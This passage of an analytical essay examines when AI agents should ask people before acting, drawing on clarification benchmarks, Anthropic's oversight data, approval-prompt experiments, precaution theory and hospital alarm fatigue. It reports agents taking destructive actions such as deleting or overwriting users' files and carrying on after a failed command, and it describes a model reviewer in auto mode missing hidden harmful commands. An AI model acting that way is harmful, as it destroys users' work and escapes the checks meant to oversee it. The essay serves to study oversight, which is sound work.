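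According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the models ask for clarification when they need it and check in before doing anything important. But Meta, whose model leads the ranking, doesn't rely on the model's judgment alone. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the company also recommends having a human confirm irreversible actions.

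### Telling complete tasks from incomplete ones

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent is always right to suspect one, but many requests outside the benchmark are complete. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell the difference, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act on one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For example, the agent has to summarize the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in the altered version the official register lists 2025 as the approved year.

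An agent gets credit for a pair only if it is right both times, so one that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25 percent. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 models scored below 50. Being good at the tasks had little to do with knowing when to hold back. (Liu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the jump on HiL-Bench may have a counterpart here that nobody has measured.)

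Some agents recognized the problem only after an irreversible action. One user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent canceled the first flight, found no suitable seat, and reported that it couldn't rebook, which left the user without a flight. It could have noticed the problem in time by looking for a seat first. An agent could avoid some of these failures by completing the steps that only read information before any that change it.

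Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied longer tasks. They used a language model to delete details from the instructions, then ran agents on the results to see which deletions mattered. Some made every attempt fail, while others were harmless because agents could work out the missing detail. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks. This table shows how often four models asked the simulated user anything:

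| Model | Tasks using many software tools | Office tasks | Changes to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of attempts | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

A model that asks for help in most attempts at one kind of task may rarely ask in another. Asking helped Claude Opus 4.5 with the tool tasks. It solved all of them in their original form. It solved 47 percent of the incomplete versions when it couldn't ask for help and 78 percent when it could.

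The number of questions also depended on what the agent was told about the user. Across 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It was also somewhat selective, asking about once per attempt when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 times per attempt when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

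Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase in an agent's instructions can do more harm than leaving the detail out. If the instructions don't mention a file at all, the agent may detect that this information is missing, but if they say only "the file", it often picks one and continues confidently.

### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent that knows it lacks information still has to work out what to ask about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. A simulated person knows facts about the day that are missing from the agent's instructions and records. For each fact h, an optimization program calculates

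regret(h) = min over plans of max{loss if h is false, loss if h is true}.

Regret is the loss that even the safest plan might incur if the agent doesn't know whether h is true. If regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h is true, so the agent has no reason to ask. Like the value of information, regret depends on whether an answer could change the decision, but it uses the worst case instead of probabilities. A fact can affect the result a great deal and still have zero regret. In a task about blending candy, for example, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged.

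Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that make no difference. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models learned 39 to 52 percent of the important facts and 32 to 41 percent of the similar but unimportant ones. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. On 17 larger tasks, this gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models in any of these tests, asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37 percent of the important facts and 39 percent of the unimportant ones.

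The first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the model had all the facts. Each model attempted each task only once, and Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, so the exact figures may change.

The simulated person answers only specific questions. It gives no useful answer to "Any other constraints?", because otherwise the agent could collect every fact at once. HiL-Bench likewise treats very broad questions as irrelevant. These rules make sense for measuring how well an agent targets its questions. But an agent that suspects it is missing something, without knowing what, would ask a broad question, as the barley agent did when it asked the expert what else it should care about. The file-clearing agent could ask the manager, "Is there any reason to keep these files that I might not know about?",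 but neither benchmark would give it credit for asking.

Real people are also less forthcoming than simulated ones. In 79 sessions, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user who has the facts. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user. Often people just said that the plan was wrong. An agent that asks a good question may therefore learn less from a real person than these benchmarks suggest.

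The models improved their plans even when told only that a plan had been rejected. Tang and colleagues tested the four models with a simulated person modeled on the real sessions, and let them revise their plans up to twice. On a scale from 0 for the best plan to 1 for an impossible one, the models' average losses fell from a range of 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62, although it asked fewer than one question per task and showed almost no sign of noticing that anything was missing until the simulated person rejected its plan.

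### Gaps that somebody could name

All these benchmarks hide or alter something that their makers wrote down. This can still be a possibility that the agent has not represented. The results therefore show how often agents overlook things that the people around them know. A company can use these results because the records manager knows about legal holds.

The results don't show how often agents notice possibilities that nobody foresaw. A benchmark can score a question, and training can reward it, only if someone has already listed the possibility it asks about. HiL-Bench also excludes any gap that "no reasonable engineer would even think to consider" and requires each gap to arise from something in the task, so there is usually a clue for the agent to find. The two identical menus would not qualify, because the only difference was on a list the agent couldn't see.

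Someone who had thought of legal holds could write benchmark tasks that each contain a clue about one, and a model trained on enough of these tasks would probably learn to ask about them. But the training and the test would both still omit whatever the benchmark's makers hadn't thought of. Records of agents at work, such as Anthropic's usage data on who stops the agent, can at least include situations that nobody anticipated.

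## What do rules, scheduled check-ins and human-initiated reviews catch that the agent cannot?

A trigger outside the agent can bring in a person even when the agent has detected no problem. Rules, scheduled check-ins, random audits and human-initiated reviews catch different errors, and some do so only after the damage is done.

### Rules about consequences

Suppose the company tells the agent to ask before doing anything it can't undo. Whoever writes this rule doesn't have to know about legal holds. A file might matter because of a lawsuit, a tax audit or something nobody has thought of, but in most such cases the company can correct a mistake as long as the file still exists. The rule's writer only has to list the actions that can't be undone, which is a much shorter list than the reasons to keep a file.

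Such a rule may affect few actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a random sample of nearly a million single actions, such as running a command, by agents using the company's Claude models. Claude itself judged the actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The file-clearing agent is unusual because its main job is irreversible, so it would ask about every file unless the company gave it a recycle bin.

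Someone still has to recognize which actions can't be undone. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, lost files during an operation that looked harmless. He had asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move them into a new folder, according to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarizes his account of how the files were lost. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

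The evidence for the loss is Gupta's report and the messages he posted from the agent, reporting that it could not find the files. The explanation is less certain. A commenter on frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, quotes Gupta as writing that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* objects that moving files to a missing folder produces an error, but that comment is about the Unix command. The Windows command normally prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, except in scripts, so the explanation also depends on how Gemini CLI ran it.

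Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, according to dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you*. An agent that follows this rule looks at the disk after each change to confirm that the change happened. If Gupta's explanation is right, the outcome depends on how often the agent looks:

| When the agent checks | What it finds | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| After trying to create the folder | No folder | None |
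| After each move | A file where the folder should be | None, because the first file still exists under a new name |
| After moving everything | One file | All but one |

A rule to check every write would have caught the error in time, even if neither the agent nor the rule's author knew how Windows treats missing folders. The agent has to check that the file is inside the folder. After the first move, something with the folder's name does exist, so an agent that checked only the name would carry on.

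A rule to ask before anything irreversible would probably not have helped, because moving files is normally easy to reverse. The read-after-write rule instead makes the agent collect evidence that it saw no need for, and that evidence reveals the misfit.

A later check can't prevent the damage when a single command does all of it. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an agent moved a folder and then tried to delete the empty original. A mistake with quotation marks made the command target the whole drive, and about 200 gigabytes were gone within minutes. The user had let the agent run commands without approval, but a person asked to approve this one might have missed the mistake. Restricting the agent to the two folders involved would have prevented the damage without anyone having to read the command.

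Newer models still cause similar accidents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Typically, the model tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This was most common when people ran OpenAI's coding tool with full access and without its protections, including automatic review.

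Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can set such rules themselves by listing actions that need permission, but that some programmers let the agent decide more for itself, partly because it saves time.

### Scheduled check-ins

Suppose the records manager reviews the agent's deletions every Friday. If errors are equally likely at any time, she finds them 3.5 days later on average, which is half the interval between reviews. She finds some within hours and others after nearly a week. Whether the review helps depends on how long the company can recover deleted files.

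| How long the bin keeps a file | Wrong deletions she can reverse if she spots every error | If she spots half of them at each review |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days | 43% | 21% |
| 7 days | 100% | 50% |
| 14 days | 100% | 75% |

The last column assumes that she looks at the same files again and that each review gives her a fresh chance to catch an error. This is reasonable if she missed the error because she was tired or in a hurry. But if she has never heard of legal holds, she will miss it every Friday, however long the bin keeps deleted files.

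The company can avoid the delay by having the agent mark files during the week and delete nothing until the manager has seen the list. An unneeded file then stays on the drive for an extra 3.5 days on average, which hardly matters for old menus. This arrangement would not suit an agent that answers customers or has to respond to an attack on a server.

Check-ins also limit how long a repeated mistake can continue. An agent might start deleting one file under legal hold per day at a random point between reviews. On average, it would delete three or four files before the next review if reviews were weekly, and about 45 if they were quarterly.

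### Random audits

An audit picks deletions at random and investigates each one thoroughly. Its main use is to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes that nobody notices. If the true rate is p, the chance that n audits all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the rate is 1 percent, the chance that 300 random audits all find nothing is 4.9 percent. So if 300 random audits find nothing, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. After n clean audits, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

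Random selection matters because the agent's other records are biased. Complaints cover only errors that someone noticed, and the agent's questions cover only cases where it had a doubt. A random audit is as likely to include a file the agent deleted with complete confidence as any other file.

Auditing is a weak way to catch individual errors. Suppose the agent has moved 10,000 files to a bin, 100 of them under legal hold. An audit of 300 files will find about three of the 100. But the company learns from the first one that legal holds exist. It can then check every file in the bin against the legal department's list and recover all 100, and the designers can add legal holds to the agent's hypothesis space.

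The estimate counts only errors that the auditor can recognize. If she recognizes half of them, 300 clean audits put the true rate below about 2 percent instead of 1. Audits also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 causes an enormous loss, 300 audits have only a 3 percent chance of including one.

### Searching for confident mistakes

People can find errors faster if they look where they expect a model to fail. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) describes a game in which people looked for cases that a predictive model would get wrong. The reward grew with the size of the model's error, so confident mistakes earned the most. The players found more errors than standard testing methods did, and many more where the model was confident. The errors they found also tended to belong to coherent areas that the model had missed entirely, rather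 than being isolated cases.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses a program to direct a person's search for a model's confident mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It may then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The program groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, and shows a person a few from each group. It then concentrates on groups where the person finds mistakes, while still trying the others occasionally. After the person found a few white dogs labeled as cats, the program would show them more white animals.

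This helps to the extent that mistakes share features the program can detect. It would work well if most legal holds were in one folder. If menus under hold are scattered among otherwise identical menus, the program has no group to concentrate on, and its search is no better than a random audit. A directed search also cannot replace the audit as a measure of how often the agent fails, because it picks cases where failure is likely.

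Both studies concern models that classify single items, and both rely on people who can recognize the right answer. AI companies now use a similar approach called red teaming, in which people try to make a language model fail. Finding an agent's mistakes is harder, because people may need to know what was on a lawyer's list to see that a deletion was wrong.

### When a person decides to step in

If two menus look identical to the agent, no trigger based on its own assessment can single out the one under legal hold. A rule about deletions, a Friday review or a random audit can't either, because each applies to both menus alike. These checks can still catch the error by showing the menu to someone who may know about the hold. Only a review that a person starts can single out the right menu, as when the lawyer who put it on the hold list tells the company not to delete it.

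She can do this only if she knows the agent is about to delete old menus. A company that wants such interventions has to show people what the agent is planning, including people outside the department that runs it.

Anthropic's study has the best data on how often people step in, and why. It covers late 2025 to early 2026. For the reasons behind each stop, Anthropic took 500,000 interruptions by users of Claude Code and 500,000 turns that Claude completed. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Claude then read each case, described why the work had stopped, and grouped similar reasons together. These were the most common:

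| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear or partial request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
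| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude mostly asks for help with questions it already knows are open, such as which of two approaches to take or what a missing password is. The largest group of human interruptions concerns things that people knew and Claude apparently didn't, or had got wrong. We would expect this if human-initiated reviews catch errors that involve possibilities the agent has not considered.

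However, the 32 percent combines missing context with corrections, so it is not a measure of such errors. A correction may concern a mistake about something Claude had considered, and Claude may have been about to ask for some of the missing context. The data also leave out every error that neither Claude nor the user noticed. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the conversations, so they relied on Claude's descriptions of why people had stopped it.

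In a separate analysis of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may be asking unnecessary questions.

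Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention however they are supervised. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some of the change may just be users adjusting their settings. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it.

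Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the tool in question, but reviewer fatigue is a real problem, and its data suggest that people can supervise without approving each step. The evidence comes almost entirely from programming, where a user can run the code to see if it works. A person watching the file-clearing agent would see one reasonable deletion after another, and watching would help only if they knew something that made one of them look wrong.

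### Blind spots that people and models share

The main objection to outside triggers is that the people who design them also fail to consider some possibilities. If nobody at the company has thought of a possibility, nobody will write a rule about it or look for it in a review.

This objection is strong against rules that list dangers, such as "never delete contracts". It is weaker against rules about consequences, because the people who write them have to foresee what the agent could destroy but not why that would matter. But Gupta's case shows that people can overlook a way to destroy something. With schedules and random audits, nobody has to foresee when to look, but the people who carry them out still have to recognize an error.

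How much a reviewer adds depends on whether the reviewer and the agent miss the same things. Suppose an agent misses 40 percent of errors, and a reviewer who looked at all of them would miss 30 percent:

| How their blind spots are related | Errors both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 12% | 70% |
| As much overlap as possible | 30% | 25% |

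If the agent and the reviewer miss errors independently, the share that both miss is the product of their miss rates, 0.4 × 0.3. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the agent misses everything that the reviewer misses, so the reviewer catches only a quarter of the agent's misses. To find out which row applies, the company would need more than the two rates. It would have to test the reviewer on errors that the agent missed, which it can collect from random audits.

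This matters most when the reviewer is a second language model. Two models trained on much the same text can both explain what a legal hold is, but both may fail to mention it when asked about an old menu. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were copies of the model that had done the work. They did little better than chance, and adding another copy would probably help even less.

Different instructions can reduce the overlap somewhat. A reviewer told to look for reasons to keep a file may think of a lawsuit when an agent told to clear space does not. Different information should help more. A second model with access to the legal department's list could find every menu on it, even if the model were an exact copy of the agent. For the same reason, a lawyer will usually review deletions better than another records manager, even if both are careful.

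### The case for precaution

An agent might also accept outside rules because it knows its own limits. Grant and Quiggin argue that a decision maker who has concluded from past surprises that she overlooks things has reason to follow a form of the precautionary principle, the idea of avoiding actions whose harms are poorly understood.

In one example, a decision-maker must choose whether to approve a project. She could first pay for a study that would reveal serious hazards, but she hasn't thought of any, so she calculates that the study is worth nothing. If she goes by expected utility alone, she approves the project without it.

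Grant and Quiggin's strong version of the principle rules out any plan that could lead to an unpleasant surprise if she has a secure option, meaning one whose results she understands. This protects her, but she never approves anything. It even rules out the study, since she might pay for it and then have to reject the project. Their modified version allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that keeps the most she could lose after a surprise below what she expects to gain without one. She may then pay for the study and approve the project if the study finds nothing serious.

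For the file-clearing agent, the secure option is to leave the file, and asking the manager is the study. With the earlier numbers, and a manager who knows about holds, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Value according to the agent | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.958 | −9.052 |
| Leave every file (strong version) | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and delete only if the manager agrees (modified version) | 0.898 | 0.888 |

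The modified version permits asking because after a surprise the agent loses only the 0.1 deducted for asking, much less than the 0.898 it expects otherwise. Grant and Quiggin prove that, under their assumptions, the modified version does better than the strong one whenever the chance of a surprise is below 50 percent, and here it is 1 percent.

The agent calculates that asking loses 0.06 per file. Its only reason to ask is the general lesson from past surprises, which doesn't show how large the benefit is. Grant and Quiggin show that even the strong version beats maximizing expected utility only if the unaware plan does worse than the secure option, and the agent can't check this itself. So the agent has a reason to accept a precautionary rule, but no proof that the rule improves results.

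The argument also applies only when one of the options is secure. Grant and Quiggin discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that every course of action has risks, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid them all, including doing nothing. They agree that the principle makes sense only where there is a secure option. Leaving an old menu on a drive comes close to being secure. An agent defending a server during an attack may have no secure option, since waiting for an answer could do as much harm as acting.

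In a second model, a developer proposes a project and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The developer gets the benefit, and any damage falls on society. If only the developer suspects unknown hazards, he doesn't study them, because a study could only give the regulator a reason to reject the project. If the regulator rejects every project that comes without a study, the developer may find it worthwhile to do one. Grant and Quiggin interpret the precautionary principle in this model as a burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

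An agent rewarded only for the space it clears is in much the same position as the developer. Even if it can tell it might be missing something, investigating can only reduce its reward. The manager could change this by refusing any deletion unless the agent shows it has checked with the legal department. She would have to introduce the rule herself, because the agent gains nothing by proposing it.

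### When the agent adopts the rule itself

Suppose the file-clearing agent works through Grant and Quiggin's argument and decides to ask before every permanent deletion. This rule is an outside trigger only if the agent still asks the next time it feels sure a deletion is safe.

If the agent reconsiders the rule for each file, it calculates each time that asking loses 0.06. It keeps asking only while it gives more weight to past surprises than to this calculation. After thousands of deletions without a complaint, it may decide that it now understands old menus and make an exception for them. The rule still depends on the agent's beliefs, so it is a self-assessed trigger, although more cautious than the value of information.

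The agent could instead ask the manager to lock the permission setting so that only she can change it. The agent's own assessment led to the lock, but once the lock is in place, that assessment no longer affects whether the agent asks about a particular file. The agent has to ask about the menu under legal hold even if it is certain that nobody needs it.

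## How many unnecessary questions does each kind of trigger cost?

Once the manager has locked the permission setting, the agent will ask about the menu under legal hold and every other file, and nearly all of the questions about other files will be unnecessary. The number of unnecessary questions for each error caught rises sharply as errors become rarer. Whether a question prevents the error depends on the person who answers it.

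### Ten errors in 10,000 actions

The table compares four triggers for a hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which would do lasting harm for a reason the agent has not considered. One is a gate, a rule to ask before any irreversible action. The number of questions it triggers is based on Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible. The other rates are invented for illustration.

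| Trigger | Questions | Errors it asks about | Unnecessary questions per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that flags 60% of errors and 5% of correct actions | 506 | 6 | 83 |
| Random audit of 1% of actions, before they happen | 100 | 0.1 | 999 |
| Gate that covers 5 of the 10 errors | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Asking every time | 10,000 | 10 | 999 |

The detector could be a novelty score, a test for misfit or any other signal of the agent's own. It flags 6 of the 10 errors, but 5 percent of the 9,990 correct actions is about 500. People who defend computer networks have the same problem. As *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) explains, even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. A detector that caught 99 percent of the errors and flagged only 1 percent of correct actions would still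 ask about 10 unnecessary questions for each error. (On HiL-Bench, a quarter to just over half of the leading models' questions were on target, but every task there had gaps.)

The gate catches an error only if the rule's author recognized that kind of action as irreversible, and the table's result for the gate depends on the assumption that this holds for half of the errors. If errors were no more common behind the gate than elsewhere, it would catch 0.08 errors on average, no better than a random audit. The figure of 0.8 percent also varies between agents. Anthropic sampled single actions, so agents that take many small steps have more weight in its estimate.

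The table understates the value of the random audit because it leaves out the other files that the company can protect once an audit has revealed that legal holds exist. It also leaves out reviews that a person starts, which require no questions from the agent but do require somebody to spend time watching.

To rank the triggers, suppose each question costs 1 and each error that gets through costs 500. For now, suppose also that the person who answers always spots an error. The total cost then depends on how common errors are:

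| Errors in 10,000 actions | Never ask | Random audit | Gate | Detector | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 595 | 330 | 701 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 2,580 | 2,506 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 24,850 | 12,580 | 10,528 | 10,000 |

The gate is the best choice with one error, the detector with 10, and asking every time with 50. With only one error, the detector is worse than never asking.

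For the file-clearing agent, the penalty is 0.1 for asking a question and 1,000 for deleting a file under legal hold, which is 10,000 times as large. With these penalties, asking every time is better than relying on the detector if there are three or more errors per 10,000 actions.

### An experiment on approval prompts

These totals assume a reviewer who never misses an error, but people fell far short of that when Anthropic tested them. Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews commands and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic described its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

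Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.) The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

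Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if people and auto mode had missed commands independently. So the commands that auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to spot, and sending them to a person would have added little protection.

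The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got through that many prompts may have been the hastier ones, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers risked little because they weren't working on their own projects. The danger was also clear from the text of the command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the harm inside tools that ordinary-looking commands ran. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of tasks under auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer. Willison accepts that people stop reading prompts, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands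 in Anthropic's experiment.

Users' everyday behavior is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August the company put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 10 actions in 10,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them. This is why the planted commands are so useful.

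Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

### When a question pays for itself

The reviewer's refusal rate can be combined with the trigger's rates to show when asking is worthwhile. Let p be the share of actions that contain an error, d the share of errors that the trigger flags, and f the share of correct actions that it flags. Let r be the chance that the reviewer stops an error when asked about it. Over N actions,

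questions = N · (p·d + (1 − p)·f), and

errors stopped = N · p·d·r.

If a question costs c and an error costs L, asking pays when the errors stopped are worth more than the questions. Dividing both sides by c and by the number of errors stopped gives the break-even point:

L / c > (p·d + (1 − p)·f) / (p·d·r).

The right-hand side is the number of questions the agent asks for each error that the reviewer stops. With the detector, the agent asks about 506 questions, 6 of them about errors. A reviewer who refuses 13.6 percent of errors stops about 0.8 of the 6, so asking pays only if an error costs more than about 620 times as much as a question. The same calculation for the other triggers, again with 10 errors in 10,000 actions, gives these break-even points:

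| Trigger | Reviewer stops every error | Reviewer stops 13.6% | Reviewer stops 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that covers half of the errors | 16 | 118 | 320 |
| Detector | 84 | 620 | 1,685 |
| Random audit, or asking every time | 1,000 | 7,400 | 20,000 |

Suppose one file in 1,000 is under legal hold, and a wrong deletion does 10,000 times as much harm as a question from the file-clearing agent. Asking about every file is then still worthwhile if the manager refuses 13.6 percent of the wrong deletions. It stops being worthwhile if she refuses only 5 percent, as testers did after they had seen 50 prompts.

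The formula leaves out the loss when a reviewer wrongly refuses a correct action. Including that loss would raise the break-even point. The formula also assumes that r stays the same however many questions the agent asks.

### Why 13.6 percent may not carry over

People seem to examine some kinds of question more closely than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans that Claude submits for approval. The higher rate indicates that users read the plans, even though many of the rejected ones were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted.

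Refusal rates also vary with the person and the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action refused 59.6 percent of these 7. At that rate, the detector's break-even point would fall from 620 to about 140. They refused a public post about the user's travels 79 percent of the time, but refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12 percent.

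An unforeseen error may be harder to recognize than any of these. However carefully she reads, r is close to zero for a manager who has never heard of the lawsuit over the menu, but it is close to one for the lawyer who put the menu on the list. People can also check carefully for the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

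If the agent asks an open question, the reviewer has to supply the missing fact, not just refuse. People in Tang and colleagues' sessions often left such facts out. A company that wants to use the formula would do best to measure r for its own reviewers by planting known errors among the agent's real questions.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience with warnings that people ignore. Their software warns doctors when a prescription could interact with another drug or set off an allergy, and doctors often override these warnings. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 percent. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two university hospitals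 overrode 1,183 of 1,302 allergy warnings (91 percent). At two other medical centers, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

A doctor can be right to override a warning. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the warning may be a duplicate, or that the doctor may have a good reason to go ahead. Override rates, like the approval rates for Claude Code, therefore need to be interpreted alongside other evidence.

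*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study can't show that the alerts were the cause, because the nurses judged their own vigilance and busier wards may differ in other ways.

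One large academic medical center installed a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later judged 92 percent of the alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew the system. The detector in the first table is much worse by this measure, since about 99 percent of its questions are unnecessary.

### Do fewer questions restore attention?

After withdrawing its system, the same hospital introduced more selective alerts. This cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily. The result is encouraging, but doctors may have accepted them more readily because a larger share were right, not because they were paying more attention to each alert.

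Yan's study separates the two better, because people in both of the groups compared here saw the same 7 excessive actions. One group decided on all 18 actions. In the other, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left 10 for the person, so the share of warranted questions rose from 39 to 70 percent. The second group refused 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 percent in the first. With 44 and 34 people in the groups, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer, better-chosen questions made people more careful. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue to build up.

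A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked them about excessive actions, they approved 133 of 199, so wanting to be asked evidently didn't make them more likely to refuse.

If attention does run out, the number of questions matters for a further reason, since each question makes the later ones less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire. One version of the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 questions. After that, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each question until it reaches 20 percent. If she had to answer all the questions from the first table in one sitting, she would stop this many of the 10 errors:

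| Trigger | Errors it asks about | Reviewer's average reliability | Errors she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 5 | 65% | 3.2 |
| Detector | 6 | 27% | 1.6 |
| Asking every time | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

Asking about all 10,000 actions stops fewer errors than asking about the 80 behind the gate. Turan's own simulation, with 125 actions by a coding agent, gave a similar result: 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about everything, compared with 42 percent when it asked about 64 percent of actions. Turan stresses that this follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet measured how quickly they tire when reviewing an agent's actions.

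If the reviewer answered 25 questions a day and started each morning rested, she would stop every error she was asked about. But she would need 400 days to answer 10,000 questions, compared with about 20 days for the detector's questions and just over three for the gate's.

### Fewer questions, or more where harm is permanent

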